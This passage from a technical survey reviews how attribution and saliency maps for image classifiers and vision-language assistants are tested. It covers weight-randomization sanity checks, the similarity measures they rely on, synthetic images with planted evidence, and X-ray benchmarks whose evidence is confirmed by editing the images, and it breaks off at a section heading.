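Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of how similar two maps are. Two are rank correlations, which compare the order in which the maps rank the pixels. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They computed one from the signed scores and the other from absolute values, which treat a pixel strongly against the answer the same as one strongly for it. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. All four were near zero when the researchers compared real maps with random noise.

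Adebayo and colleagues passed the plain gradient map and Grad-CAM because both changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. A method that multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's failed for the same reason. For one X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, guided backpropagation drew virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and a completely random one.

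With two methods that multiply the gradient by the input, one of them Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the rank correlation ignoring signs stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so which parts of the outline counted for or against the answer had become arbitrary.

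Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. With SSIM, its curve is at the top of the plot, alongside those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may be enough to give any two of them a high SSIM score.

### How random weights can draw an outline

Adebayo and colleagues explain the outlines with a very small network. It slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a gray image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is then

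gradient = Σ aₖ · wₖ

where the sum runs over the nine filter positions that include the pixel, wₖ is the weight that falls on it, and aₖ is 1 if the filter's result at that position is positive and 0 if not. In an evenly colored area the pattern of ones and zeros is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. A random filter therefore traces the edges of a racket about as well as a learned one.

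Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes the map look like the image, whatever the network has learned. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value 0, so their product with any gradient is 0 and the digit stands out.

### Why passing proves little

Failing this test is much stronger evidence against a method than passing is for it, because a map can depend on the weights without showing which image regions affected the model's answer. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and drew the resulting noise as a map would pass.

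This test can't distinguish a correct map from one that ranks the regions in reverse, because reversing both the original and the randomized map leaves the rank correlation between them unchanged. Gradient-weighted attention, which ranked the important regions last on LLaVA-1.5, would get the same result if its ranking were reversed.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 image classifiers, two of them vision transformers. Pretraining made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it did not consistently improve their agreement with the regions that annotators had marked. This shows only that maps can depend more on the weights without being more plausible.

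### When the right map is the same for both models

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail this test because of the images used. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one both respond to it. Correct maps of the two networks would look alike, and even a perfect method would fail.

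They describe this as confounding: the task determines both what the model has learned and what the test images look like. To separate the two, they average over several tasks that could involve the same image x:

effect of the weights = Σₜ [map(x; Mₜ) − map(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Mₜ is a model trained on task t, and M′ is the random model. The original test amounts to using only the natural task, such as naming the digit.

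Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture held a digit and sometimes an added shape; one network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape. They also put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with a label that depended only on the espresso. In all of these tasks, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. When the picture held two objects, guided backpropagation highlighted the one that mattered for the task.

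This disproves the strong claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights. But for ordinary photographs of a single object, a viewer still can't distinguish a trained model's map from a random model's. The evidence is also limited to example maps compared by eye, a kind of comparison that Adebayo and colleagues had shown to be unreliable. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate methods, since both methods they tried now pass.

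Testers can deal with the confounding more easily in assistants, because the question determines the task. If a photograph shows a whole tennis match and the question is about the racket, a trained model should respond to the racket more than to the other objects, unlike a model with random weights.

### Layer order, noise and two repairs

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) summarizes other objections, which Binder, Weber and colleagues raised in 2023. One concerns the order of the cascade. When only the top layers are random, the layers below still detect the same features, and the strongest of these can dominate the computation further up. Many networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so carry features past the random layers. A faithful map should then change only a little, but the test counts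 a small change against it.

Another objection is that the similarity measures favor noisy methods. Two unrelated noisy maps are about as dissimilar as maps can be, so a method whose maps are mostly noise appears very sensitive to the weights. Gradient maps of deep networks are often noisy. Binder and colleagues also criticized scaling each map by its lowest and highest values, because these values vary almost arbitrarily from method to method.

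Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs. The smooth version computes the map 50 times, adding a little noise to the image each time, and averages the maps to remove much of their noise before comparing the trained and random models. As expected, gradient methods then did worse, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one classifier and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise that averaging can remove explains about a tenth of the gap.

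The efficient version needs only two maps, one from the trained model and one from a completely random one. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative rise in entropy:

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

The idea is that a random model's map should contain less information and look more disordered, so a higher score is better. This avoids the problems with similarity measures and layer order, but it doesn't measure whether the map has moved. Entropy depends on which scores occur in a map, not where they occur. Suppose a map marks two visual tokens out of 256, both on the racket, and after randomization it marks two in the sky just as strongly. The entropy is the same, so the method scores 0 even though its map has changed completely.

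The two versions rank methods very differently. Guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient in the efficient version, and none of the ten methods was best on every combination of model and images. Maps made of random numbers did not always come last. Hedström and colleagues also tested each version's reliability by checking whether its results withstood small disturbances and responded to large ones. At least one repaired version beat the original in all 16 comparisons, though often by less than the variation between runs. The maps from all ten methods changed to some extent when the weights did, so every method passed by a simple yes-or-no standard.

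### The similarity measure can decide the result

In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) randomized all the weights of a small vision transformer that classifies medical images. The model has about 250,000 parameters and divides each image into 196 patches. The table's "built-in" map comes from scores that the model itself computes for each patch. Cosine similarity compares two maps as lists of numbers and is 1 when the lists are proportional. Overlap is the share of a map's top 10% of patches that remain in the top 10% after randomization, and the value expected by chance is 0.10.

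| Map | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

By cosine similarity, the built-in map hardly changed. By overlap, its top patches after randomization had no more in common with the original ones than chance would produce. Cosine similarity is misleading here because the scores are all positive and fairly even. For two unrelated maps whose scores have the same mean and the same standard deviation,

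expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A value of 0.963 corresponds to c = 0.2. Two unrelated maps whose scores vary by 20% around their mean are therefore already this similar. Comparing maps with white noise, as Adebayo and colleagues did, can't reveal the problem, because real maps are smoother than white noise and often have no negative scores.

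Angelakis calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly weight-sensitive method on all four measures in the study (the fourth compares the maps as probability distributions). The overlap results contradict this, because Integrated Gradients kept more of its top patches after randomization than any method except attention rollout, and over twice as many as chance. RISE does best by overlap, but probably for the reason Binder and colleagues gave. Angelakis used only 128 masks per map, and even on the trained model, the maps had a correlation of only 0.011 with simple patch-by-patch occlusion, so they contained little information for randomization to destroy. With 28 maps per method, small differences in the table are not meaningful.

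Measures can also disagree in the other direction. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG16, an older photograph classifier. Their method, SplitLRP, rewrites the network as the difference of two networks without negative weights and propagates relevance through them. After randomization, its maps had a rank correlation of at least 0.999 with the originals, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. DeepLIFT, another method that passes scores back through the network, had a rank correlation of 0.27 and an SSIM of 0.72. SplitLRP therefore clearly fails by rank correlation while DeepLIFT does fairly well, but by SSIM DeepLIFT is the less sensitive of the two.

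Rank correlation and overlap are the better measures for region maps, because the deletion and insertion areas depend only on the order of the regions and viewers look mainly at the brightest spots. A SplitLRP map from the damaged network would have practically the same deletion and insertion areas as the original. Zimmermann and Loho think SplitLRP is insensitive because, without negative weights to cancel them, the numbers grow so large during the backward pass that the last layers hardly matter. Since they left the rest of VGG16 intact, their result doesn't show how SplitLRP would respond to a fully random network.

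*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran the whole cascade on a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16. After every layer was randomized, a relevance propagation map kept a rank correlation of 0.454 (ignoring its sign) with the original map, the highest of any method compared. By the paper's measure, the routes that relevance takes back through the network had almost nothing in common between the trained and random models. A map adds up a huge number of these routes at each patch, so the routes can change while the sums stay similar. That may explain why the map failed the test, but a viewer sees only the sums and can't tell from them that the routes changed.

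### Taking an assistant apart

Nobody appears to have published a full cascading randomization test on an assistant that generates text, so the closest evidence comes from the tests on the two vision transformers. An assistant has more parts than a classifier, and randomizing each part tests something different.

| Randomized part | What is lost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | The link between internal values and words | All processing of image and question |
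| Decoder blocks (the language model's layers) | The combination of image and question | The visual tokens |
| Connector | The conversion of image features for the language model | The encoder's features and the language model |
| Vision encoder | Everything learned about images | The language model |

A cascade from the top would randomize the components in the order the table lists them, taking the decoder blocks from last to first. Randomizing only the connector may be the most revealing single step, and it takes little compute. The encoder still separates racket from court, and the language model can still process the question, but it can no longer interpret the visual tokens. If the map still singles out the racket, the likely source is the encoder's grouping of similar patches.

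The tester has to use teacher forcing, which means fixing the output to the original answer at every step. A classifier with random weights still has a score for "racket", but an assistant with random weights writes unrelated tokens. A map for those tokens would differ from the original because it explains different words. If the original answer is "yes", teacher forcing makes both maps explain "yes", even though a random model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives that word a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

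Two technical details could spoil the test. Some language models use the same weights for the output layer and the input words, so randomizing the output layer also scrambles the question unless the tester makes a separate copy first. Very small random weights are also a problem. Every decoder block has skip connections, so a block with such weights adds almost nothing and lets the learned features through. Shuffling the trained weights within each block avoids this because it keeps their typical size.

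### Attention maps don't change until the cascade reaches them

What follows is reasoning from how these models work, and nobody seems to have measured it on an assistant. The attention weights in decoder block ℓ are

A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

where d is a fixed size and softmax converts the numbers into proportions. Block ℓ computes Q and K with its own weights from the output of block ℓ − 1, which depends only on the text, the image and the parts further down. No weight from a higher block or the output layer enters the formula. With the text forced, randomizing any of those leaves the raw attention map of block ℓ exactly as it was.

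Suppose the decoder has 32 blocks and the map comes from block 14. A cascade has 35 steps, counting the output layer, the connector and the encoder as one each. The map stays identical to the original for the first 19 steps. If its similarity then drops to 0.1 and stays there, the average over the cascade is 0.59. A map from block 32 that behaved the same way would average 0.13. The block-14 map scores worse because of its position, not because it is less accurate about its own block. Starting the cascade from the vision encoder removes this bias, because every attention map can then change at the first step.

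The lack of change also points to a limitation of the block-14 map, which can show where block 14 took information from but not whether the answer used it. Two assistants could share their first 14 blocks and give opposite answers, and with the same text their block-14 maps would be identical.

Attention rollout combines all the blocks but not the output layer, so its map should stay the same when the output layer is randomized, then change gradually as the blocks are. The map may not be flat at the end of the cascade, because random attention is often spread almost evenly over the preceding tokens, and multiplying such layers together shifts weight toward the beginning of the sequence. Visual tokens usually run from the top left of the image to the bottom right, so the top would look more important whatever the image showed. Trained models can also concentrate attention on a few tokens regardless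 of content, which can keep the maps similar too.

### What to expect of gradient, relevance and occlusion maps

A single attention step is enough to show how other maps should respond to a random output layer. This too is a calculation and not an experiment. Let Aᵢ be the attention that the answer pays to visual token i, vᵢ the vector it receives from that token, and w the output layer's weights for "yes". With attention held fixed, the score for "yes" is

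s = Σᵢ Aᵢ (w · vᵢ)

The gradient with respect to vᵢ is Aᵢw. Its size is proportional to Aᵢ for any w, so a map of gradient sizes ranks the tokens in the same order as attention, even when w is random. The table shows other maps for an image with three tokens, which receive attention of 0.6 (racket), 0.3 (court) and 0.1 (sky). In the trained model, w · vᵢ is 2, 1 and 0. With one random output layer, it is −1, 0.5 and 1.

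| Map | Formula | Trained: racket, court, sky | Random: racket, court, sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Aᵢ | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | Aᵢ (w · vᵢ) | 1.20, 0.30, 0.00 | −0.60, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | max(w · vᵢ, 0) | 2.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.50, 1.00 |
| Occlusion | Aᵢ/(1 − Aᵢ) · (w · vᵢ − s) | 0.75, −0.21, −0.17 | −0.98, 0.36, 0.15 |

The Grad-CAM formula leaves out a constant factor. The occlusion formula assumes that the model redistributes a removed token's attention proportionally among the other tokens. Relevance propagation gives the same numbers as gradient × input here.

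The rank correlation between the two gradient × input maps is −0.5 with signs. Without signs it is 1, because the racket's score is still the largest. Relevance maps on assistants may therefore pass or fail depending on whether the tester keeps the signs, as Integrated Gradients did. This matters for published rankings because Yuan and colleagues order tokens by absolute size. Grad-CAM doesn't multiply by attention, so it should change most when the output layer is randomized. The Token Activation Map also depends directly on the output layer and should change as soon as that layer is randomized. But patches with similar features will still get similar scores, so the new map may still outline whole objects, though different ones.

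At the end of the cascade, if the tester covers regions with blur, an occlusion map from the random model may highlight detailed areas, just as an edge detector would. Blur changes a patch with racket strings a lot, but it leaves a patch of clear sky looking the same, so no network, trained or random, can react to it there. Filling the regions with noise or unrelated image content instead should reduce this effect.

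### Controls from other images and other questions

A similarity of 0.454 after randomization is hard to judge without knowing how similar two maps are when they have no reason to be. The best source for that number is the trained model's own maps of different images. These share whatever the method does to every image, such as smoothing or favoring the center. The tester can then compute how much similarity is left over:

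excess = (S_random − S_images) / (1 − S_images)

S_random is the similarity between the trained and random models' maps of one image, and S_images is the average similarity between the trained model's maps of different images. If S_images were a correlation of 0.40, an S_random of 0.454 would give an excess of 0.09, and nearly all of the similarity would come from patterns the method produces whatever the image. If S_images were 0.05, the excess would be 0.43, and the map would show much of the photograph's own structure even without learned weights.

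Noisy methods need a further comparison. The tester can make two maps of the same image with the trained model, adding a little noise to the image each time. If those two maps correlate at only 0.5, then a correlation of 0.5 between the trained model's map and the randomized model's map means that randomizing the weights changed the map no more than the noise did.

With an assistant, unlike an ordinary classifier, the tester can also keep the image and change the question, which requires no randomization. The tester asks the trained model "Is there a tennis racket?" and "Is the sky cloudy?" about the same photograph and compares the maps. If they are nearly identical, the method is marking whatever stands out in the picture. The two questions must need different evidence, because the maps for "Is there a racket?" and "Is anyone playing tennis?" could be the same for good reason.

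## Synthetic images with planted evidence

To check whether a map marks the right place, which a randomization test can't do, the tester can draw an image from scratch so that only one region determines the answer. Suppose a white image contains a red square, a blue square and a green square, each with a random letter inside, and the question is "Which letter is in the red square?" If the model reads the letter correctly and the map marks the blue square, the map is wrong.

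### Networks that follow a known rule

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) controlled both the evidence and the way the model used it. Its framework, SMERF, draws up to three white objects on a small black image: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. A rule assigns each image a label, and a small network learns the rule from examples. Under the simplest rule, the label is 1 whenever the large box is present. A harder rule requires both boxes. Under another, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise. Kim and colleagues then tested the network on new images that differed in a single object, to confirm that it relied only on the objects in the rule.

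They tested 10 methods on seven rules. A map succeeded if more than half of its total fell on the objects that mattered. Under the two rules that involve one object, most methods succeeded on average, though the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did not. Adding an irrelevant object drew part of the map toward it, even when the rule stayed the same. Under the five rules that involve several objects, every method's average fell. Only a version of relevance propagation succeeded on every combination of objects, and only for one of the five rules. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a viewer couldn't have told from its maps which rule a network followed.

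A map can't highlight the absence of an object, such as a missing box that makes the label 0 or the lack of a racket when an assistant correctly says that a picture contains none. Planted-evidence tests therefore work best with answers that depend on something visible.

### Questions about rendered objects

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) applied the idea to question answering. Arras and colleagues rendered 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 solid shapes on a gray surface, and asked questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that draws a scene also records which pixels belong to the sphere. A network trained for this task answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they scored only the maps for correct answers. The table shows the share of a map's total that fell on the object the question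 asked about and the share that fell on any object.

| Map | On the right object | On any object |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Integrated Gradients puts almost none of its attribution on the background, but about a quarter falls on objects the question doesn't ask about. Without those objects in the images, it would have looked like the best method.

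These results are almost the reverse of those from the randomization tests, which Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomizing a model reveals little about how well a method explains the original one. Their numbers support Yona and Greenfeld's defense of guided backpropagation. About 80% of the highlighting that method places on objects falls on the right one, which would be very unlikely if its maps didn't depend on what the network had learned.

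The scores are best cases because Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and reported the one that scored highest on the same questions. Integrated Gradients compares the input with a blank image, and it scored 0.71 when that image was an average gray but only 0.27 when it was black, the choice its inventors recommended. Grad-CAM scored low partly because its maps have low resolution. Another of their measures selects the map's top pixels, as many as the object contains, and calculates the fraction that fall inside the object. On that measure Grad-CAM scored 0.17 overall but 0.55 for large objects, the same as the plain gradient.

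### Two models and one shortcut

CLEVR-XAI assumes that a network used the right object if it answered correctly. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove that assumption by training two models with the same architecture to reason differently. The images are grids of colored shapes, with questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?"

In one training set, every red square is left of the circle, so counting all the red squares always gives the right answer, even if the model ignores the circle. In the other set, the generator adds red squares that are not left of the circle, so counting all of them gives too high a number. When a question has several conditions, the generator places, for each condition, at least one red square that fails only that condition. A model that ignores any condition then makes mistakes.

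A faithful map should include the circle for the model that compares positions and omit it for the model that only counts. Belsare and colleagues found that widely used methods failed to distinguish the two models. This is stronger evidence against a method than a low overlap score, because faithful maps of the two models would differ.

The paper also offers a proof that the evidence in each image is unique, in that altering any irrelevant shape leaves the answer the same. This claim is slightly too strong, since turning a green triangle left of the circle into a red square would change the count. The proof is also about the task, and only the paired training connects it to what the models do. Both models learned only this task, so it is unclear how well the finding applies to a general-purpose assistant.

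### Needle in a Patched Haystack

Zimmermann and Boussard (2025) tested three downloadable models in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*. ColPali and ColQwen are retrieval models, which search a collection of document pages for those that match a typed query. The third model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, is a general assistant.

ColPali computes one vector for every word piece of the query and one for every patch of the page. The page's score is

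score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

where qᵢ is the vector of word piece i, dⱼ is the vector of patch j, and the dot measures how similar they are. Each word piece is matched with its most similar patch, and the similarities are added up. The map for a word shows its similarity to every patch.

Zimmermann and Boussard built four sets of images, each a grid with one special patch:

- In the patch set, the special patch is black and the others are white.
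- In the single-word set, the special patch contains a word and the others are empty.
- In the multi-word set, the other patches all contain a different word.
- In the text set, the other patches contain filler text, so that the image looks like a page.

They sized each image so that its grid lines fell exactly on the borders of the model's own patches. Otherwise the word could straddle several patches, and a map might miss it for that reason alone. (Some words still had to cover more than one patch to be legible.) They then moved the special patch through every position in the grid and scored each map in four ways:

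- Accuracy is 1 if the map's highest patch is a special patch, and 0 if not.
- Score is the average similarity at the special patches.
- Rank is the share of all patches that score higher than the best special patch, so 0 is perfect.
- Distance is how far the map's highest patch is from the nearest special patch, divided by the grid's diagonal.

Accuracy and distance can give very different impressions of the same map. On ColPali's 32 by 32 grid, a peak right beside the black patch gets an accuracy of 0, the same as a peak in the opposite corner, but its distance is only 0.02.

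On the patch set, ColPali's maps never ranked the black patch first, at any position. Judged by accuracy alone, they would be no better than random maps, which would rank it first about once in 1,000 tries. Yet the black patch usually ranked near the top, so the maps did contain information about where it was. At some positions, however, its rank was as poor as 0.98. Many of these positions seem to be in an O-shaped area near the bottom left, where Zimmermann and Boussard found that the vision encoder's output was itself faulty. ColPali also did poorly along the borders.

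ColQwen's maps had a different bias, which grew toward the bottom left. On the patch set, its accuracy was 1 at some positions and 0 at others. An average over the grid would have hidden this variation, and a test with the black patch in only one place could have given an accuracy of either 1 or 0, depending on the position.

As the images looked more like real documents, accuracy generally rose and the peaks moved closer to the special patch. Gemma 3 did best on the single-word images, while the retrieval models did better on images full of text, which resemble what they were trained to search.

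To test whether related meanings interfere, Zimmermann and Boussard chose 10 pairs of related adjectives and 10 pairs of unrelated ones. They put one word of each pair in the special patch and filled the rest of the grid with the other. With related words, the average rank got worse by 0.03 for ColPali and 0.09 for ColQwen, as expected if similar words are easier to confuse, but improved by 0.14 for Gemma 3. Zimmermann and Boussard suggest that training for retrieval increases the confusion by making a model match individual words. That could explain why related words harm Gemma 3 less, but not why they improve its rank, and 10 pairs of each kind are too few to settle the question.

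The test covers only similarity maps, leaving out gradients, relevance propagation, occlusion and the maps designed for assistants. It also doesn't check whether the model found the word. For the retrieval models, the highest patch in the map is the one that enters the score. If ColPali's map peaks on a white patch, ColPali did match the query to that patch's vector, so the fault may lie in the model and not in the map. But the vector may also contain information from elsewhere in the image, in which case the map marks the wrong place. Gemma 3 doesn't use these similarities to produce its answers, so there is much less reason to think its maps explain them.

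### What a sound test needs

Each of these tests leaves some room for a false conclusion. Five conditions would rule out the main ones.

| Condition | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| The model answers correctly | The map is wrong, when the model never found the evidence |
| The answer changes when the planted item changes | The map is wrong, when the model answered from something else |
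| A decoy stands out as much as the evidence | The map is faithful, when it marks whatever stands out |
| The evidence appears in many positions | The map is faithful, when it favors the place where the evidence happens to be |
| The text doesn't give the answer away | The map is wrong, when the model ignored the image |

Models can fail to answer correctly even when the image is simple. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, colored one cell of a 24 by 24 grid red and asked for its coordinates, counting any answer within three cells as correct. LLaVA-1.5 was right 10.4% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL 6.1%. A random guess would be counted as correct about 4.5% of the time, so Qwen2.5-VL barely did better than guessing. The 0.17% chance level they report is for naming the exact cell.

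Newer models still make mistakes with coordinates. In *Lost in the Grid* (2026), printing row and column labels along the border raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 23.3% to 75.4%. Even GPT-6.1's accuracy fell to 43.3% on flat-colored mazes without grid lines, and the labels raised it to 88.8%. The models evidently detect the target but miscount the rows and columns. A planted-evidence question should therefore ask what an item is, such as a letter or a color, rather than where it is.

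If wrong answers stay in the sample, the results are hard to interpret. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also had models count how often two lines cross. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 28% to 49% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 48% to 63% for Qwen2.5-VL, but the patches with the crossings still received less attention than the average patch. This suggests that attention maps miss evidence the models use, but the averages include wrong answers, for which the maps might be accurate because the models may not have used the crossings. Measuring how much a map overlaps with the objects can't replace checking the answers. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), Grad-CAM's overlap changed with the wording of the question in much the same way for images with fewer than 10 objects and images with more than 30, although the models made much larger counting errors on the crowded images.

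The tester can check that the answer depends on the planted item by drawing two versions of each image that differ only in that item. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses such pairs, with colored shapes on a 3 by 3 grid. If the planted item is a letter, changing it from K to T is better than erasing it, because both images look equally normal and both have a correct answer. The tester should also change the other items and confirm that the answer stays the same.

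Requiring correct answers to both images of a pair also excludes models that answer from the text alone, since they would give the same answer twice. Asking the questions without any image first is still useful, because a badly written set could lose most of its pairs. Even questions about realistic pictures can be hard to guess. *VisualNeedle* (2026) contains 300 questions about small details in crowded scenes, and none of the models tried without the image got more than 10% right.

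### What a decoy changes

Suppose the only item in an image is the evidence, a red square with a letter in it. The image is divided into a 24 by 24 grid, and the square covers four of the 576 patches. A random map peaks on the square 4/576, or 0.7%, of the time. A map that always marks the most eye-catching item, whatever the question, peaks on it every time, so the test can't distinguish that map from a correct one.

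Now add a blue square of the same size and contrast, also with a letter in it.

| Map | Red square only | With an equal decoy | With a stronger decoy | Right for both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| Most eye-catching item | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the last column, the tester asks about the red square and then the blue one in the same image, and counts a success only if the map is right both times. The random map is redrawn for each question. A map that ignores the question can't pass. Yona and Greenfeld's picture of an espresso beside a baboon had a natural decoy, but their network was right on only about 77% of such pairs, so they couldn't be certain of the correct map for every image.

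A map that works like an object detector would still pass, because it marks any object mentioned in the question. To catch such a map, the tester needs a decoy that fits the same description, as in GridVQA-X. For example, the tester could draw two red squares, one on each side of a star, and ask for the letter in the square to the left of the star. An object detector would have no basis for marking one square more strongly than the other. The star is now evidence too, since moving it can change the answer, so a map that peaks there isn't wrong.

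The score expected by chance depends on both the measure and the size of the evidence. On Zimmermann and Boussard's scale, a random map has an average rank of 0.50 when the evidence covers one patch and 0.20 when it covers four, because only the best-ranked of the four counts. A method could therefore seem to improve only because the planted word was longer and covered more patches.

Ties can similarly raise accuracy, because some scoring programs count a hit if any of the tied highest points lies on the evidence. If a random map gives its top score to 100 of the 576 patches, there is a 53% chance that they include at least one of the four evidence patches. *Playing the Network Backward* found this problem in real comparisons on image classifiers. Maps made of large uniform pieces had hundreds or thousands of pixels tied for the top score, and most of their advantage disappeared when the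 program picked one of those pixels at random. Averaging every map onto the same coarse grid also brought the leading methods' scores closer together.

### From drawn images to photographs

When Kim and colleagues repeated their tests with photographs of baseball stadiums behind the letters and boxes, the maps got worse. In the worst cases, every method fell far short of the halfway mark, even under the simplest rules. The researchers conclude that SMERF gives roughly an "optimistic upper bound" on how well a method will do in realistic conditions.

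Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) found less of a difference in *FunnyBirds*. They rendered artificial bird species with removable beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails, and trained networks to tell the species apart. When they tried real backgrounds and textured parts, the networks learned to ignore the additions and the results hardly changed. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups score maps. Any weight a map puts on the stadium lowers its SMERF score, whereas FunnyBirds mainly compares the bird's parts with one another. A busy background could spread a map's weight more thinly without changing which part ranks first.

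Both groups trained their networks on the artificial images. A general assistant hasn't been trained on them, and a white grid with one black square may be less like its training data than a cluttered photograph is. ColPali failed with the black square, but its maps improved as the images became more realistic. For a model of this kind, failure on the simplest image is therefore a poor guide to how it handles an ordinary page.

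Methods can rank differently even from one artificial test to another. Guided backpropagation easily beat Grad-CAM in CLEVR-XAI but did worse in SMERF, where Grad-CAM did well under the simple rules. Relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients were among the better methods in both. That is modest evidence in their favor, but the networks tested were small and, unlike assistants, had no attention layers.

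Adding realistic clutter can make synthetic images more like real ones while keeping the planted evidence controlled. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background can distract a map but shouldn't help a network name the shape, so the paper assumes that the network relies on the shape itself. Changing only the shape and checking that the answer changes would test this assumption directly. The same check works on edited photographs and X-rays.

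## Real images whose evidence is confirmed by editing

A real X-ray has no planted evidence, but it may come with a box drawn around a finding. To test whether a model depends on that finding, the tester can erase it with an image editor and ask the question again. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds a test set called MedGround-Bench this way and scores 11 existing map methods on it.

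### How a box becomes verified evidence

The X-rays come from three public collections with boxes: ImaGenome, VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR. Xiong and colleagues turned each finding into a question of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" They used only abnormalities that are present, so the right answer is always yes. For each model, a question then has to pass three checks:

1. The model answers yes to the original X-ray.
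2. An editor erases the finding inside the box, and the model now answers no.
3. The editor changes the area outside the box instead, and the model still answers yes. This edit happens twice, once with the instruction "No [finding]" and once with "No abnormality".

The second check removes models that always answer yes, as well as answers based on another part of the image. The third removes answers that change whenever someone alters the image.

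The editor is RadEdit (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a diffusion model trained on about 488,000 chest X-rays. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Given a region and a short text, RadEdit redraws the region to match the text. Here, it replaces the finding with something like healthy tissue.

Xiong and colleagues ran the checks on six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, first asking for a direct yes or no and then for step-by-step reasoning. They ended up with 3,940 samples, 1,880 direct and 2,060 with reasoning. A sample is a question paired with a model, so one X-ray can appear several times.

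### Few questions survive

The three collections supply 6,170 questions. The table combines their published figures to show how many questions each model answered correctly in direct mode and how many passed all three checks.

| Model | Answered correctly | Passed all checks | Share of correct answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.0% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.7% | 2.3% | 9% |
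| Gemma3-4B | 59.8% | 3.6% | 6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 63.3% | 4.6% | 7% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53.0% | 9.1% | 17% |
| MedGemma1.5-4B | 61.3% | 7.7% | 12% |

Most correct answers failed a check, but a model can fail even when it uses the finding. The published counts don't separate the possible reasons for failure. The answer may have come from elsewhere in the X-ray, the editor may have left traces of the finding, or an edit outside the box may have changed the answer. The model may also have been so confident that erasing the finding lowered the probability of "yes" without changing the answer. If the probability falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the question passes the second check. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.55, the question fails, although the drop is 11 times as large.

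Because of this selection, the benchmark covers only correct answers that depend on the box. It can't test maps on cases where the model is wrong or has used the wrong part of the image. In the remaining samples, the evidence is where a person would expect it, so a map that works like an object detector would score well.

The selection also favors large boxes. In ImaGenome, findings that span more than two anatomical regions make up 27.8% of the original questions but 44.7% of those that pass the filter. Xiong and colleagues correctly cite this to show that the filter doesn't discard evidence spread over several regions, but the larger share also makes the test easier for maps that highlight much of the image.

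### A map of the whole image comes out on top

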